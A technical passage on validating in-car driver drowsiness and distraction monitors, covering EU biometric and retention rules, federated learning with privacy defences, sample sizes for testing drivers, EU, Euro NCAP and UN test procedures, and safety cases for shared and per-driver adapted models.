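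A driver drowsiness and attention warning (DDAW) system must begin monitoring less than five minutes after the car exceeds 70 km/h. The European Commission also provides for a "learning phase" in which the system adapts to the driver, and which ends if the system issues a warning. This makes sense, because data from a driver sleepy enough to trigger a warning doesn't show how that driver normally behaves. The technical requirements don't specify how long the learning phase can last or whether it must fit within the five minutes.

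The ADDW rules also forbid the system to identify the driver, though it may use camera images. They define biometric personal data as data, produced by specific technical processing of a person's characteristics, that "allow or confirm" that person's unique identification. An eye aspect ratio of 0.21 hardly meets this definition, since many people share it. An average face embedding of 512 numbers might, because face recognition compares such embeddings. Of the adaptation methods described earlier, personal thresholds are therefore less likely to count as biometric data than a stored baseline of normal glances or a stored mean embedding, even if the monitor never uses the baseline or embedding to recognise anyone.

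The ADDW rules require the system to function "without relying on" biometric data, which might permit an optional extra that uses such data. The DDAW rules require the system to do without biometric information "in normal operation mode", which might allow its use during set-up. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019), the law on which both sets of rules rest, points towards a stricter reading. Its preamble states that these systems should work without "any kind of biometric information", including facial recognition. A preamble helps to interpret a law but does not itself create obligations.

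The tightest limit is on retention. Under Article 6(3), the two systems may not continuously record or retain data beyond what they need for their purpose within a closed-loop system. The article also bars third parties from ever accessing the data and requires the data to be deleted immediately after processing. The regulation does not define "closed-loop system", "third party" or the point at which processing ends. If processing ends once the software has measured the eyelids, the system must delete the image but may be able to keep the resulting threshold. On a broader reading, the threshold is itself data from the driver and should be deleted at the end of the trip.

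The table shows what these rules seem to leave possible.

| Method | What the car keeps | Position under the EU rules |
|---|---|---|
| New calibration on each trip | Nothing after the trip | Allowed within the time limits |
| Profile that the driver selects, with a few thresholds and offsets | A few numbers | Probably allowed, but the deletion rule leaves some doubt |
| Profile with an average face embedding | Hundreds of numbers | Doubtful, because they may allow identification |
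| Profile selected by face recognition | A face template | Forbidden for the ADDW system itself, unclear if another system in the car does it |
| Fine-tuning on images saved over several days | Images of the driver | Hard to reconcile with immediate deletion |
| Sending images out of the car for labelling | Copies elsewhere | Appears to conflict with the closed loop |

Face recognition by another system, such as one that adjusts the seat, also falls under general data protection law. EDRi's *Remote biometric identification*, a guide from a European digital-rights network, explains that this law prohibits processing biometric data in principle but allows exceptions. The guide counts unlocking one's own phone by face among the generally accepted uses. Restoring a driver's seat position by face seems similar, but it is less clear whether the seat system may then pass the driver's identity to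 the distraction monitor so that it can load that driver's thresholds. Identifying the driver by a key, a phone or a menu selection would avoid this legal doubt.

Fine-tuning inside the car may still be possible if the software uses each image for one small update and then deletes it. The software would then be unable to replay the driver's earlier images or test the new model on them. Checking that the updated model still recognises dangerous states requires recordings, but these can come from paid volunteers and be stored in the car at the factory. A carmaker can also recruit owners for a separate study with its own recording equipment, since Article 6(3) covers only the two mandatory systems. The participants in 100-Driver signed consent forms for such use.

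Calibrating afresh on each trip is legally the simplest method, but it is also the most likely to learn a tired driver's state as normal. The remedy described earlier is to keep the widest reliable eye opening from previous trips, which requires storing only one number per profile. The rules allow a system to retain only the data it needs to function, and there is a good argument that it needs this number. A developer should still ask the approval authority before designing a system that relies on storing it, and check the European Commission's *ADDW Q&A* (2025), which answers stakeholders' questions on how to apply the distraction rules.

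### Shared cars, rentals and work vehicles

Stored profiles work best in a household where the same two people drive the same car. Even there, the car will sometimes load the wrong profile without telling the driver. In the earlier example, the two drivers' open eyes measure 0.21 and 0.32, and their personal thresholds are about 0.16 and 0.24. If the car uses the second driver's threshold for the first driver, it counts their open eyes as closed and the alerts start at once. If it uses the first driver's threshold for the second driver, their lids must droop by about half, instead of a quarter, before it counts their eyes as closed.

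The monitor can catch many such mix-ups without identifying anyone, by comparing the eye opening in the first minute with the stored value and returning to the standard settings if the two are far apart. Two people with similar eyes would pass this check, but using each other's thresholds would do little harm. A sleepy driver with the right profile can also fail the check. If the stored threshold is lower than the standard one, the standard one is safer whether the driver is sleepy or has the wrong profile. If the stored threshold is higher, the monitor should keep it until it has better evidence that the driver has changed, because lowering it could hide sleepiness.

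An opened driver's door can mean that the driver is changing. The DDAW rules already allow a manufacturer to make opening that door a condition for restoring the system to normal operation after a restart. A monitor could use the same signal to discard a temporary calibration, so that when two people swap seats at a motorway service area, the first driver's calibration is not applied to the second.

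Subaru's system in the United States can store a driver's choice to keep the warnings off, but profiles in EU cars also cannot do this. Both systems, including their warnings, must return to normal operation when someone starts the car, except after the short restarts that the DDAW rules allow for. This prevents one driver's choice from carrying over to the next, but a driver who gets many false alarms has to turn the warnings off again on every trip.

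Recording each driver is impractical for rental cars. A car with 100 customers a year would need as much recording every year as the whole 100-Driver dataset. Few customers would set up a profile for a weekend, and those who did would leave personal data in a car that belongs to someone else. The practical choice is a good shared model with a new calibration on each trip. The same applies to car-sharing, although the driver's account could carry a few thresholds from one car to the next. The thresholds would then leave the car, which again raises the question of what "closed loop" means.

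Recording is easier to organise in company vehicles. A haulage firm knows who is driving, sees its drivers regularly, and could schedule three recording sessions in working time. But a driver who fears for their job cannot easily refuse, so their signature is weak evidence of free consent. A profile that tracks a driver's normal eyelid opening over months might also show poor sleep or illness, and an employer could use that information to decide who keeps a route.

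The third-party rule offers some protection, because an employer who wants footage or drowsiness scores from the mandatory systems appears to be a third party. The rule doesn't cover a separate monitor the firm installs itself, which is subject only to general data protection law. A carmaker can avoid much of the problem by keeping all adaptation inside the vehicle, giving the fleet manager no access to it, and making sure the shared model is good enough for drivers who decline adaptation, since they would not have a free choice if declining meant dozens of false alarms a month.

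### Training across cars without pooling the images

Federated learning trains one model on data from many cars while the images stay where the cameras recorded them. A server sends the current model to a group of cars. Each car trains it further on its own images and returns only the changes to the parameters. The server averages these changes and adds them to the model:

W ← W + (ΔW₁ + ΔW₂ + … + ΔWₖ) / K,

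where W stands for the model's parameters, ΔWₖ is the change from car k, and K is the number of cars in the round. The server then sends out the new model and the process repeats.

A carmaker could learn this way from far more faces than it could recruit for a study, but the result is still a shared model. The added variety may narrow the unseen-driver gap, but it does not provide the gaze offset or normal eye opening of someone who buys a car next year.

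Keeping the images in the car doesn't guarantee privacy either, because an attacker can sometimes reconstruct training images from the parameter changes. In *SecureDrive-FL*, Gül, Tunuguntla and colleagues (2026) combine two defences. Differential privacy limits how much any single image can affect these changes and adds random noise. Encryption then protects the largest changes, which the server can add up without reading. They tested the system on ten activities from two public datasets, using six simulated cars that each held images of three to five drivers.

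| Method | Accuracy, no attack (%) | Attacker intercepts and replaces updates (%) | Two of six cars send malicious updates (%) | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain federated learning | 93.8 | 10.4 | 10.4 | 6 minutes |
| Encryption only | 95.8 | 95.0 | 14.0 | 21 minutes |
| Noise only | 80.0 | 10.4 | 74.0 | 147 minutes |
| Both (SecureDrive-FL) | 82.2 | 78.2 | 73.6 | 160 minutes |
| Trimmed mean | 94.4 | 95.2 | 91.4 | 6 minutes |

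The noise causes the drop in accuracy, about 12 to 14 percentage points, and most of the 25-fold increase in running time. Errors rise from 6 to 18 per 100 images, which is a large increase for a safety system. All of this ran on one computer with 128 GB of memory, so the running times are a poor guide to how long it would take on a car's hardware.

The formal privacy guarantee is also weak. Differential privacy measures protection by a number ε. Apart from a very small failure probability, adding or removing one training example can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε. The setting of ε = 4 applies to a single round and allows a factor of about 55. Over all 120 rounds, Gül and colleagues calculate a total ε of about 48.9, which allows a factor of more than 10²¹ and so guarantees almost no privacy. The noise may still defeat practical attacks, but the guarantee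 does not show that it does. The guarantee also covers only one image at a time, and a car would hold thousands of similar images of the same person.

The malicious updates are a safety problem as well as a privacy one, since a few hacked cars could stop every other car from detecting phones. A much simpler defence, the trimmed mean, did better against them. It discards extreme values before averaging, and it kept accuracy above 91% under both attacks while taking no longer than plain federated learning. It doesn't hide the updates from the server, so a carmaker that needs both kinds of protection would have to combine methods.

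Gül and colleagues do not report a test on unseen drivers, so the 93.8% may have been measured on people whose images were also in the training data. Each simulated car also had a more varied set of drivers than most real cars, which have one or two. With less variety in each car, the cars' updates would differ more from one another, and averaging them might work less well.

It is also uncertain whether EU law allows the mandatory systems to take part. The car would have to keep images until the next round of training, but the law requires it to delete them immediately after processing. The car would then send its parameter changes to a server, which Gül and colleagues point out is often run by a cloud provider or another outside company. If an outsider can reconstruct a face from those changes, it is hard to argue that no third party has access to the data. Encrypting every update in full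 would strengthen the carmaker's argument, and in this test it took about as long as encrypting only the largest changes.

The main limitation of federated learning is that it still needs labelled data. The simulated cars held images that researchers had already labelled, but a real car records hours of video with nobody to mark the phone calls in it. If each car labelled its own video with the current model, averaging would not remove mistakes that most of the cars share. The method suits tasks where ordinary use supplies the labels, such as learning gaze direction from touchscreen presses, but ordinary use does not supply labels for drowsiness.

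## How many drivers a test needs, and what current tests require

Developers can test a model on only a sample of drivers, whether they ship one shared model or adapt it to each driver. The number of drivers in that sample limits what the test can show about future customers, even if the result is perfect.

### What a perfect result can prove

Suppose a share q of all intended drivers would fail the test because their misses or false alarms exceed the limits M and F. If the developer picks n drivers at random, the chance that none of them fails is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for q gives the 95% upper limit:

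q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the true share were any larger, more than 95% of such tests would have turned up at least one failure.

| Drivers tested, all of whom pass | Share of drivers who could still fail |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A monitor that fails a quarter of its users could therefore still pass with ten out of ten drivers. Even a 5% failure rate would affect 50,000 drivers in a million cars with one driver each.

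A test that requires every driver to pass will often reject a good monitor. If only 1% of drivers would fail, a sample of 59 still has a 45% chance of including at least one of them. The developer can test more people so that the test can allow some failures. One failure among 93 drivers, or two among 124, also gives an upper limit of 5% on the share of drivers who would fail. The same monitor would pass the first of these tests 76% of the time and the second 87% of the time.

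The developer has to set the number of drivers and the number of permitted failures before testing. A monitor that fails 5% of drivers has about a 5% chance of passing the 59-driver test, but a 14% chance of passing at least once in three attempts. The calculation also assumes that the test drivers are a random sample of the intended drivers. Employees and volunteers who live near the test track are not a random sample, so a small upper limit calculated from them may be wrong.

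The same arithmetic applies to the events recorded for each driver. To show with 95% confidence that one driver's miss rate is below 10%, the monitor must catch all of 29 dangerous states, or miss at most one of 46 or five of 103. To show with the same confidence that the driver gets fewer than one false alarm per five hours, the test needs 15 hours with no false alarms, or 39 hours with at most three.

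### Why more frames do not help

Test reports often give the number of images, which can make a small sample look large. In the earlier example, 20 drivers with 1,000 frames each provided about as much information as 40 independent frames, because the correlation ρ between two frames of the same driver was 0.5. This effective sample size is the total number of frames divided by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of frames per driver.

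If the monitor is right on 90% of these frames, treating all 20,000 as independent gives a 95% margin of error of 0.4 percentage points. With 40 independent frames, the margin is about 9 points. However many frames the developer records, the effective number of frames cannot exceed the number of drivers divided by ρ. Even if ρ is only 0.1, that limit is 200.

The correlation ρ also measures how much the monitor's accuracy varies between drivers. With an average accuracy of 90% and a ρ of 0.5, the individual drivers' accuracies have a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points. A high ρ in a pilot test therefore means that the monitor works well for some drivers and badly for others.

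For estimating how many drivers would fail, the relevant sample size is 20, the number of people, rather than 20,000 or 40. In *Beyond aggregate scores*, Florez-Zela (2026) benchmarks models that judge whether an eye is open, and calculates uncertainty by resampling people instead of images. One of the test sets has 9,377 images but only five people. To compare two models on it, Florez-Zela takes the difference between them for each person and reverses the signs of these differences in every possible combination. Five people give 32 combinations, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625. Even a very large difference between two models therefore couldn't reach the usual 5% significance level.

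### Groups within the sample

A sample that is large enough overall can still include far too few of the people most likely to have problems. If 5% of drivers have unusually narrow eye openings, a random sample of 59 will contain about three of them. Even if the monitor works for all three, it could still fail for up to 63% of people with such eyes.

To get the same 5% limit for a group, the developer needs 59 people from that group. One person can count towards several groups, such as women, people over 55 and people who wear glasses. But a monitor can work for people with narrow eyes and for people with glasses, yet fail for people with both. Three bands each for stature, age, skin tone and eye opening, and two sexes, make 162 combinations, so testing 59 people in each would take 9,558 drivers. No developer will test that many, so developers have to choose groups and combinations based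 on known causes of failure. For example, the combination of glasses and narrow eyes is worth testing because both affect the image of the eyelids.

### The EU drowsiness test

The European Commission requires manufacturers to test a driver drowsiness and attention warning (DDAW) system on at least ten people, each of whom must produce at least one event that counts as a correct warning or a miss. If each person produces only one, every participant's sensitivity is either 0% or 100%, and a system that correctly warns five of the ten averages 50%, above the required 40%. A system with a true sensitivity of only 30% would still have a 15% chance of getting five or more right. On an open road, the required average drops to 35%, so four of ten are enough, and the same system's chance of passing rises to 35%.

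The Commission's preferred criterion, a sensitivity above 20% for 95% of participants, is much stricter if it works as intended. If sensitivities follow a normal distribution, as the annex assumes, the average minus 1.645 standard deviations must exceed 20%. With ten participants and one event each, the system must then give at least nine warnings. But the annex also describes the figure as the lower bound of a 90% confidence interval, which usually describes uncertainty about an average. That bound is the average minus only 1.645 standard deviations divided by √10, so five warnings would be enough. A developer who wants to protect individual drivers should use the stricter calculation. They should also record several events per person, because a normal distribution fits poorly when every score is 0% or 100%.

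The scoring also favours the system. A warning counts as correct if the driver's previous or next sleepiness rating is 7 or higher. A missing warning counts against the system only if the rating reaches 8 and does not fall back to 7 at the next rating. If a driver stays at 7 for an hour, any warning in that hour is therefore scored as correct, but the system is not penalised for giving none.

Neither criterion limits false alarms. Under the general requirements, the manufacturer must avoid or minimise errors, but the pass mark depends only on sensitivity, so a system that warned constantly would score 100%. The test also excludes up to 30 minutes of results from the system's learning phase, so it may not cover a driver who falls asleep 20 minutes into a trip.

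Some of the sampling rules are sound. The ten participants must not have been involved in developing the system. If the manufacturer adds participants who were involved, the system must pass both with and without them. The manufacturer can report a subset of a larger study, but may not drop anyone who produced a countable event unless the test went wrong or the person's ratings were unreliable. The annex does not specify whether appearing in the training data counts as involvement in development, so a careful developer should keep test drivers out of the training data here too.

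The manufacturer must also document the participants' demographics, the criteria for including or excluding people, and each participant's data. A technical service, the body that carries out tests for the approval authority, checks this evidence and may ask for the raw data. It also runs at least one test the manufacturer has proposed. The system passes that test as soon as it gives a warning, and the technical service may repeat a failed run up to twice.

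### The EU distraction test

For advanced driver distraction warning (ADDW), the European Commission requires a spot check with at least one test driver. By default, this person wears no glasses, hat or mask and has no facial hair. The driver's eyes must also be close to the height and position the cabin was designed for. The manufacturer may allow glasses, beards or a wider range of eye positions. The default driver therefore lacks several of the features that most often cause trouble for a camera.

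The driver looks at up to 14 places, including each knee, the lap, the gear lever and the infotainment screen. The driver looks at each place once at 20 to 35 km/h and once at 50 to 65 km/h, and keeps looking until the warning comes or is at least three seconds overdue. If the system misses a look, the technical service repeats the test up to twice, with the driver doing something different each time. A place counts as failed only if the system misses all three looks, and one failed place fails the whole system.

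This spot check reliably catches a system that cannot detect the test driver's gaze, or that misses every look toward one part of the cabin. It is much less likely to catch a system with a moderate miss rate. If a system misses 20% of looks at random, the chance of three misses in a row is 0.8%, and it would pass all 28 tests about 80% of the time. A system that misses 30% would pass them all almost half the time. The check also doesn't count false alarms.

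One person who passes gives an upper limit of 95%, so the spot check says almost nothing about other drivers. That evidence has to come from the manufacturer's documentation, which the technical service receives before the spot check. It must include:

- results of repeated tests with human drivers, with their number and demographics;
- the criteria for including and excluding participants, chosen to ensure that the system is effective for "a representative part of the driving population in the Union";
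- a statement that the participants suit the vehicle's intended buyers;
- evidence that the system works in different weather and light;
- a list of the system's limitations, with evidence of how each affects performance.

These are sensible requirements, but the annex sets no minimum number of participants, no required sensitivity and no limit on false alarms for this evidence. The system also only has to be effective within its declared limitations, which can include characteristics of the driver. If a manufacturer lists narrow eye openings as a limitation, poor results for people who have them may not count against the system. An assessor should read the list of limitations before the results and work out what share of the intended drivers they exclude.

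### What Euro NCAP asks for

Euro NCAP, an organisation that publishes safety ratings of new cars, goes further on driver variety, though a car can go on sale without a rating. Driver monitoring is worth 25 of the 30 points in its *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026), whose current version dates from July. To receive any of those 25 points, the manufacturer must show that the monitor works throughout each range below.

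| Characteristic | Range in which the monitor must work |
|---|---|
| Age | 16–18 to 80 |
| Sex | Male and female |
| Stature | From a woman at the 5th percentile to a man at the 95th |
| Skin tone | All six types on the Fitzpatrick scale |
| Eye opening when alert | 6 to 12 mm |
| Glasses | Lenses that pass over 70% of the light the camera uses, including thick rims |
| Facial hair | Shorter than 20 mm and longer than 150 mm |
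| Face covering | Protective mask |

The monitor is allowed to stop working when the driver has very dark sunglasses, a hat, a fringe over the eyes, thick eyelash make-up or a hand at the top of the steering wheel, but it must then notify the driver within ten seconds. This is better than the EU's minimum for ADDW, which lets a manufacturer disclose such limitations in written information.

Euro NCAP also distinguishes "owl" movements, in which the head turns, from "lizard" movements, in which mostly the eyes move. To pass the test for long owl glances away from the driving task, a monitor has to detect looks at all five test locations: both side windows, the passenger's footwell, the passenger's face and the infotainment screen.

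The protocol covers a wide range of people, but the evidence can come from very few of them. Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Dossier Guidance* (2025), which tells manufacturers what evidence to submit, suggests ten people chosen by height, eight of them from roughly the middle 90%. It also suggests three men and three women, two people for each pair of skin types, and one for each band of eye opening. If the only participant with an eye opening of 6 to 8 mm passes, up to 95% of such drivers could still fail.

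The guidance suggests detection rates of 80% for most types of long distraction and 60% for short distractions and phone use. It marks these values as "NOT a pass criteria" and averages them over participants and gaze locations. A monitor that detected 90% of distractions for nine of ten participants and none for the tenth would average 81%, above both values.

For false alarms, the guidance suggests recording 60 to 200 hours of ordinary driving, half by day and half by night. The target for each type of distraction is 0.05 false alerts an hour, or one in 20 hours. Sixty hours without a false alert would be just enough to show with 95% confidence that the average rate across the recorded drivers meets this target. The recordings are much too short to test the targets for rarer warnings, which are 0.005 an hour for sleep and 0.001 for an unresponsive driver. Those would take 600 and 3,000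 hours without a false alert. The guidance suggests only one person in each group for this dataset, so three people could cover every group. If three people drove 20 hours each without a false alert, the rate for any one of them could still be 0.15 an hour.

Euro NCAP's laboratories then check parts of the manufacturer's claims. Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026) requires the test driver to fall within the ranges in the protocol but sets no minimum number of drivers. Euro NCAP randomly selects at least half of the claimed gaze locations that are unrelated to driving tasks such as checking a mirror. For each test, the driver wears a randomly chosen cap, brimless hat, face mask or pair of dark sunglasses. Random choice is a strength because a manufacturer cannot prepare for one known combination.

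A test driver also takes every car on public roads and notes unjustified warnings, such as a distraction alert when the driver is looking at the road. If the problem is serious, Euro NCAP may withhold or withdraw the points for that feature. This is a useful check on false alarms that the EU spot check lacks, but the result depends on how the monitor performs for that particular driver.

### The UN regulations and the case for modest requirements

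UN Regulation No. 183 is based on the EU's ADDW rules. Its companion for drowsiness, No. 182, follows the EU's DDAW rules, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Driver Drowsiness and Attention Warning (DDAW) System*. Approval under the UN regulations therefore does not necessarily rest on a larger sample of drivers than approval in the EU.

The drowsiness regulation may become more demanding. The document list in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 182* shows that in October 2025, before the vote, the working group had an Australian paper on improvements for the next version and another on how manufacturers should validate their systems.

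The European Commission defends its modest drowsiness requirements partly on the same grounds as its distraction limits, saying that the technology is immature and that people differ. It adds that the systems measure drowsiness only indirectly, and that neither a fixed set of tests nor a machine that imitates a driver could fully test them. It also wanted the requirements not to favour any one technology.

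The single test driver for ADDW has a similar origin. Laxton, Oliveira and colleagues (2022), in *Technical support to assess the upgrades necessary to the advanced driver distraction warning systems*, drafted proposals for the Commission after reviewing the literature and consulting 21 companies and other interested parties. They concluded that they could not yet offer authorities a test that covered a wide enough variety of people. There was little systematic research on whether the systems worked, manufacturers had little experience with them on the market, and nobody could supply evidence for an acceptable rate of misses or false alarms. They recommended the spot check for basic functions and left the manufacturer to provide evidence on the wider population.

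Laxton and colleagues acknowledged that spot checks do not cover enough variation between drivers to validate a system for the population, as the people they consulted had pointed out. Recording people in everyday driving instead gives realistic results, but someone has to review the video, and letting people become distracted in real traffic raises ethical and safety questions. Many of those consulted also wanted tests that were simple and repeatable across all vehicle types.

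These are good reasons for a low pass mark, but weaker ones for a small sample. A regulator could accept 40% sensitivity from an immature technology and still ask for results from 60 people, which would show how unevenly the failures are spread across drivers. The argument from inexperience is also weaker now that manufacturers fit ADDW to almost every new passenger car and van in the EU.

### Scoring in which a strong result cannot offset a failure

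When a test averages results across drivers, a monitor's good results on some drivers can offset poor results on others. A weighted score that combines accuracy, speed and robustness has the same weakness, because a very fast model can score well even if it fails to detect closed eyes. Non-compensatory scoring prevents this by setting a minimum, called a gate, for each requirement and rejecting any system that falls below any of them.

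Florez-Zela set two main pass/fail requirements before comparing six small eye-state models. For speed, a model had to process a pair of eyes on a small embedded computer within 33.3 milliseconds in at least 95% of runs, which is fast enough for 30 images a second. For a minimum level of safety, it had to recognise at least half of the open eyes and at least half of the blinks under each of 21 distortions of the test images, made with noise, blur and changes in brightness.

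| Model | Time per pair of eyes (ms), limit 33.3 | Worst recognition rate for either class, minimum 50% |
|---|---|---|
| ShuffleNetV2 | 12.7 | 0% |
| MobileNetV3-Large | 23.6 | 18% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 46.9 | 16% |
| EfficientFormer-L1 | 50.9 | 1% |
| DeiT-Tiny | 52.7 | 31% |
| RepViT-M1.0 | 64.1 | 0% |

No model passed both gates, and Florez-Zela selected none. All six had scored very well on clean images from unseen people, with macro-F1 between 0.957 and 0.979. He recalculated an older weighted score for four of the models, and the resulting ranking was misleading. ShuffleNetV2 came first under about 75% of all possible weightings, but in its worst condition it recognised none of the eyes in one class.

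The limits are a matter of judgement, and Florez-Zela points out that his safety gate is meant for comparing models, not certifying cars. A model that catches half of all blinks would be a poor basis for a drowsiness warning. A driver monitor also needs a gate for each driver, because this one pools the images of 11 people within each condition, and a model could pass while failing completely for one of them.

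Each added gate also makes a good monitor more likely to fail the test by bad luck. If it has a 1% chance of failing each of 20 independent gates, it will fail at least one 18% of the time. The developer should therefore set few gates, collect enough data for each, and decide in advance what happens after a failure.

### A test plan

The plan below uses the earlier example limits, a miss rate of 10% and one false alarm per five hours, and is meant to show that at most about 5% of drivers fall outside them. Every participant must be a driver the model has never seen. If the monitor calibrates itself or adapts to its owner, it should do so in the test exactly as it would for a customer.

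| Part of the test | Drivers | What each driver does | When a driver fails | Pass rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distraction and false alarms | 124, drawn at random from the intended drivers | 103 staged distractions over two days, and 39 hours of ordinary driving | More than 5 misses, or more than 3 false alarms | At most 2 drivers fail |
| Groups at risk | 46 in each group | The same | The same | At most 1 driver fails in each group |
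| Drowsiness | 59, drawn at random | Three sessions in which the driver becomes sleepy | No warning in any of the three | No driver fails |

The 103 distractions can consist of seven looks at each of the 14 places in the ADDW spot check, plus five acted activities, such as a phone call. At about 25 seconds each, they take about 45 minutes. If the monitor cannot detect a driver's looks at the lap, it will miss all seven and fail the test for that driver. Moments when the camera cannot find the face count as misses. The staged part should take place on a closed track or in a stationary car.

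The false-alarm part needs far more driving, about 4,800 hours in total, but only a small part of the video needs labelling. The developer can lend each participant a car for six weeks and review only the video around each warning. Participants would need to consent to the recording.

If the monitor's true miss rate or false-alarm rate for a driver is above the limit, that driver has at least a 95% chance of failing. If at most two of the 124 drivers fail, probably no more than about 5.3% of all drivers are outside the limits. A good monitor that missed 1% of dangerous states and gave one false alarm every 50 hours, for every driver, would pass the first part about 90% of the time.

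The groups should follow the causes of failure found so far. A reasonable first list is people with an eye opening of 6 to 8 mm, people who wear glasses, people over 75, people with the darkest skin types, and people who sit unusually high or low. If one of 46 drivers in a group fails, the upper limit on that group's failure rate is 10%, which is looser than the limit for the whole population but far better than the evidence from one or two people. Five groups need at most 230 further drivers, and fewer in practice, because members of the random sample count towards their groups and one person can belong to several. People recruited for a trait must not count towards the random sample's failure rate, because they would make it unrepresentative.

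For drowsiness, the plan can support only a weaker claim. Showing a miss rate below 10% for one driver would take at least 29 sleepy episodes from that person, which is impractical. Three sessions per driver can still reveal drivers whom the monitor never warns. If all 59 drivers receive at least one warning, such drivers make up less than 5% of the population. A monitor that catches 90% of every driver's sleepy episodes has a 94% chance of passing, while one that catches 40%, the average the EU test requires, has almost no chance.

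A strong result in one part cannot make up for a failure in another. If the monitor passes with the random sample but fails for people with narrow eyes, the developer has to fix it and repeat the test with new people. A developer who can test only 20 drivers can still run a useful test, but even if the monitor passes for all 20, the developer should report the upper limit of 14% next to the result.

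## Arguing that the monitor is safe in service

A test result applies to the drivers, cars and software in the test. To argue that the monitor is safe in customers' cars, the developer also has to show that those cars run the same software, that the test drivers resemble the buyers, and that the car responds acceptably when the monitor fails. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It breaks that claim into sub-claims and gives evidence for each. A careful safety case also lists defeaters, facts that would undermine a sub-claim even if the evidence for it is accurate.

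### One model for every driver

With the example limits used earlier, the overall claim for a shared model could be that, for at most about 5% of intended drivers, the monitor misses more than 10% of dangerous states or gives more than one false alarm per five hours, and that the car limits the harm to those drivers.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The limits are strict enough for this use | Analysis of speeds, glance lengths and what the car does when nobody is watching the road | Drivers switch the warnings off even at the permitted false-alarm rate |
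| The monitor stays within the limits for unseen drivers | The test plan above, with results for each driver | A test driver also appears in the training data, or the volunteers differ from the buyers |
| It works for groups at known risk | Separate results for each group | An untested combination, such as thick glasses and a low seat |
| Production cars match the tested car | Software version records and tests on production hardware | A supplier changes the camera, or engineers compress the model after the test |
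| The car responds safely when the monitor cannot read the driver | Tests with dark glasses, a blocked camera and poor light | The monitor reports an attentive driver when it sees no face |
| Failures in service come to light | Counts from cars, complaints and follow-up tests | Drivers who never get a warning have nothing to complain about |

The limits for the whole car have to become requirements for the machine-learning component. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, shows how to do this for a self-driving car's road-sign detector. He starts from the number of stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles. He then uses the frame rate and the car's speed and braking to set a requirement that the detector find the sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres.

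A driver monitor needs a similar calculation. Suppose a warning requires 20 consecutive frames above the threshold, at 20 frames a second, and has to come within 3.5 seconds, or 70 frames. If each frame of a phone call has a 95% chance of passing the threshold, independently of the others, the chance of getting 20 in a row in that time is about 93%. With a 90% chance per frame, it falls to about 62%, so a model that is right on nine frames out of ten would fail to warn in time on about 38% of phone calls.

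Hawkins combines missed signs, false detections and position errors into a single measure with a minimum of 0.90, and notes that the developer must justify that meeting this minimum satisfies all three requirements. For a driver monitor, the limits on misses and false alarms should stay separate, as they are in the test plan.

The weakest part of this safety case is the commitment to reduce harm to drivers outside the limits, because the car cannot identify them. It can respond when a driver's face is hidden from the camera, but not when the face is clearly visible and the model classifies that person's phone calls as normal driving with high confidence.

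### One model for each driver

Per-driver fine-tuning breaks the link between the test and the car. Let θ₀ be the parameters the developer tested, Dᵢ the data from driver i, and A the fine-tuning procedure. Driver i's car then runs

θᵢ = A(θ₀, Dᵢ),

which is a new model that did not exist at the time of the test. Results for θ₀ do not cover it, because fine-tuning can change any of the model's outputs, including its response to closed eyes. A million cars with two regular drivers each would contain two million such models.

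The developer can instead test procedure A by running the test plan on each participant's own adapted model. If at most two of the 124 adapted models fail, the procedure probably produces a failing model for no more than about 5% of drivers. This holds only if customers supply the same kind of data as the participants did, and only for as many updates as the test included.

Repeated updates are a serious problem for this argument. If each weekly update had a 0.1% chance of making the monitor unsafe for its driver, and nothing corrected the fault, about 5% of drivers (1 − 0.999⁵²) would have an unsafe model after a year. A six-week test of 124 drivers would have a 48% chance of finding no unsafe models. A developer can avoid this accumulation of risk by letting the model adapt a fixed number of times and then freezing it.

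The safety case for adapted models needs all the sub-claims for a shared model, plus these:

| Additional sub-claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptation keeps the monitor within the limits for its driver | Tests of each participant's adapted model on later days | Customers adapt the monitor when tired, or follow the instructions carelessly |
| No update removes the response to rare dangerous states | A check on stored recordings after every update | The model recognises other people's closed eyes but not this driver's |
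| Each driver gets their own model | Tests in which drivers swap profiles | Two people share a profile |
| The car detects a bad model and replaces it | Tests with deliberately damaged models | The replacement also fails for this driver |

### Restricting and checking the adapted model

A developer can make the second case easier by limiting what may change. If only the eyelid threshold is personal, the gaze model and activity classifier stay as tested. Suppose the threshold can vary only between 0.15 and 0.25. Lowering it can only reduce the number of frames that count as closed, so a simple eye-closure rule has the most misses at 0.15 and the most false alarms at 0.25. Testers can run every recording at both limits, and the results for any personal setting will lie between those two. The developer still has to show that calibration chooses a suitable value for each person, because a driver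 whose open eyes measure 0.21 would get constant alarms at 0.25.

A developer who fine-tunes the classification head can bound how much its output changes. Suppose the head computes a raw score s for phone use and converts it into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). If the embedding never has a length above R, and fine-tuning may move the head's weights by a distance of at most r, then s can change by at most rR. With rR set to 0.5 and a warning threshold of 0.75, any frame to which the shared model gave a probability above about 0.83 stays above the threshold after fine-tuning. This guarantee is only relative to the shared model. The bound also limits the benefit of fine-tuning, which cannot lift a frame above the threshold if the shared model gave it less than about 0.65. A driver whose phone calls get a probability of 0.10 would need a far larger change, and allowing it would weaken the guarantee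 for all other frames.

The check on stored recordings described earlier can catch a general loss of ability, but it does not prove that the model can recognise when the car's own driver is asleep, because the car has no labelled example of that driver sleeping and probably never will.

Returning to the shared model after a failed check makes sense only if the shared model is safe for that driver. It isn't safe for the drivers who most need adaptation, so for them the car has to treat the monitor as unavailable instead of quietly switching to a model that is known to fail.

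Another option is to run both models and warn if either detects danger. The adapted model then cannot suppress a warning from the shared one, so misses cannot rise above the shared model's level, whatever happens during fine-tuning. False alarms, however, can reach the combined total of the two models. This suits a driver whose phone calls the shared model misses, but it can't help a driver with narrow eyes who gets too many false alarms. It also takes more computing power.

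### What the standards ask for

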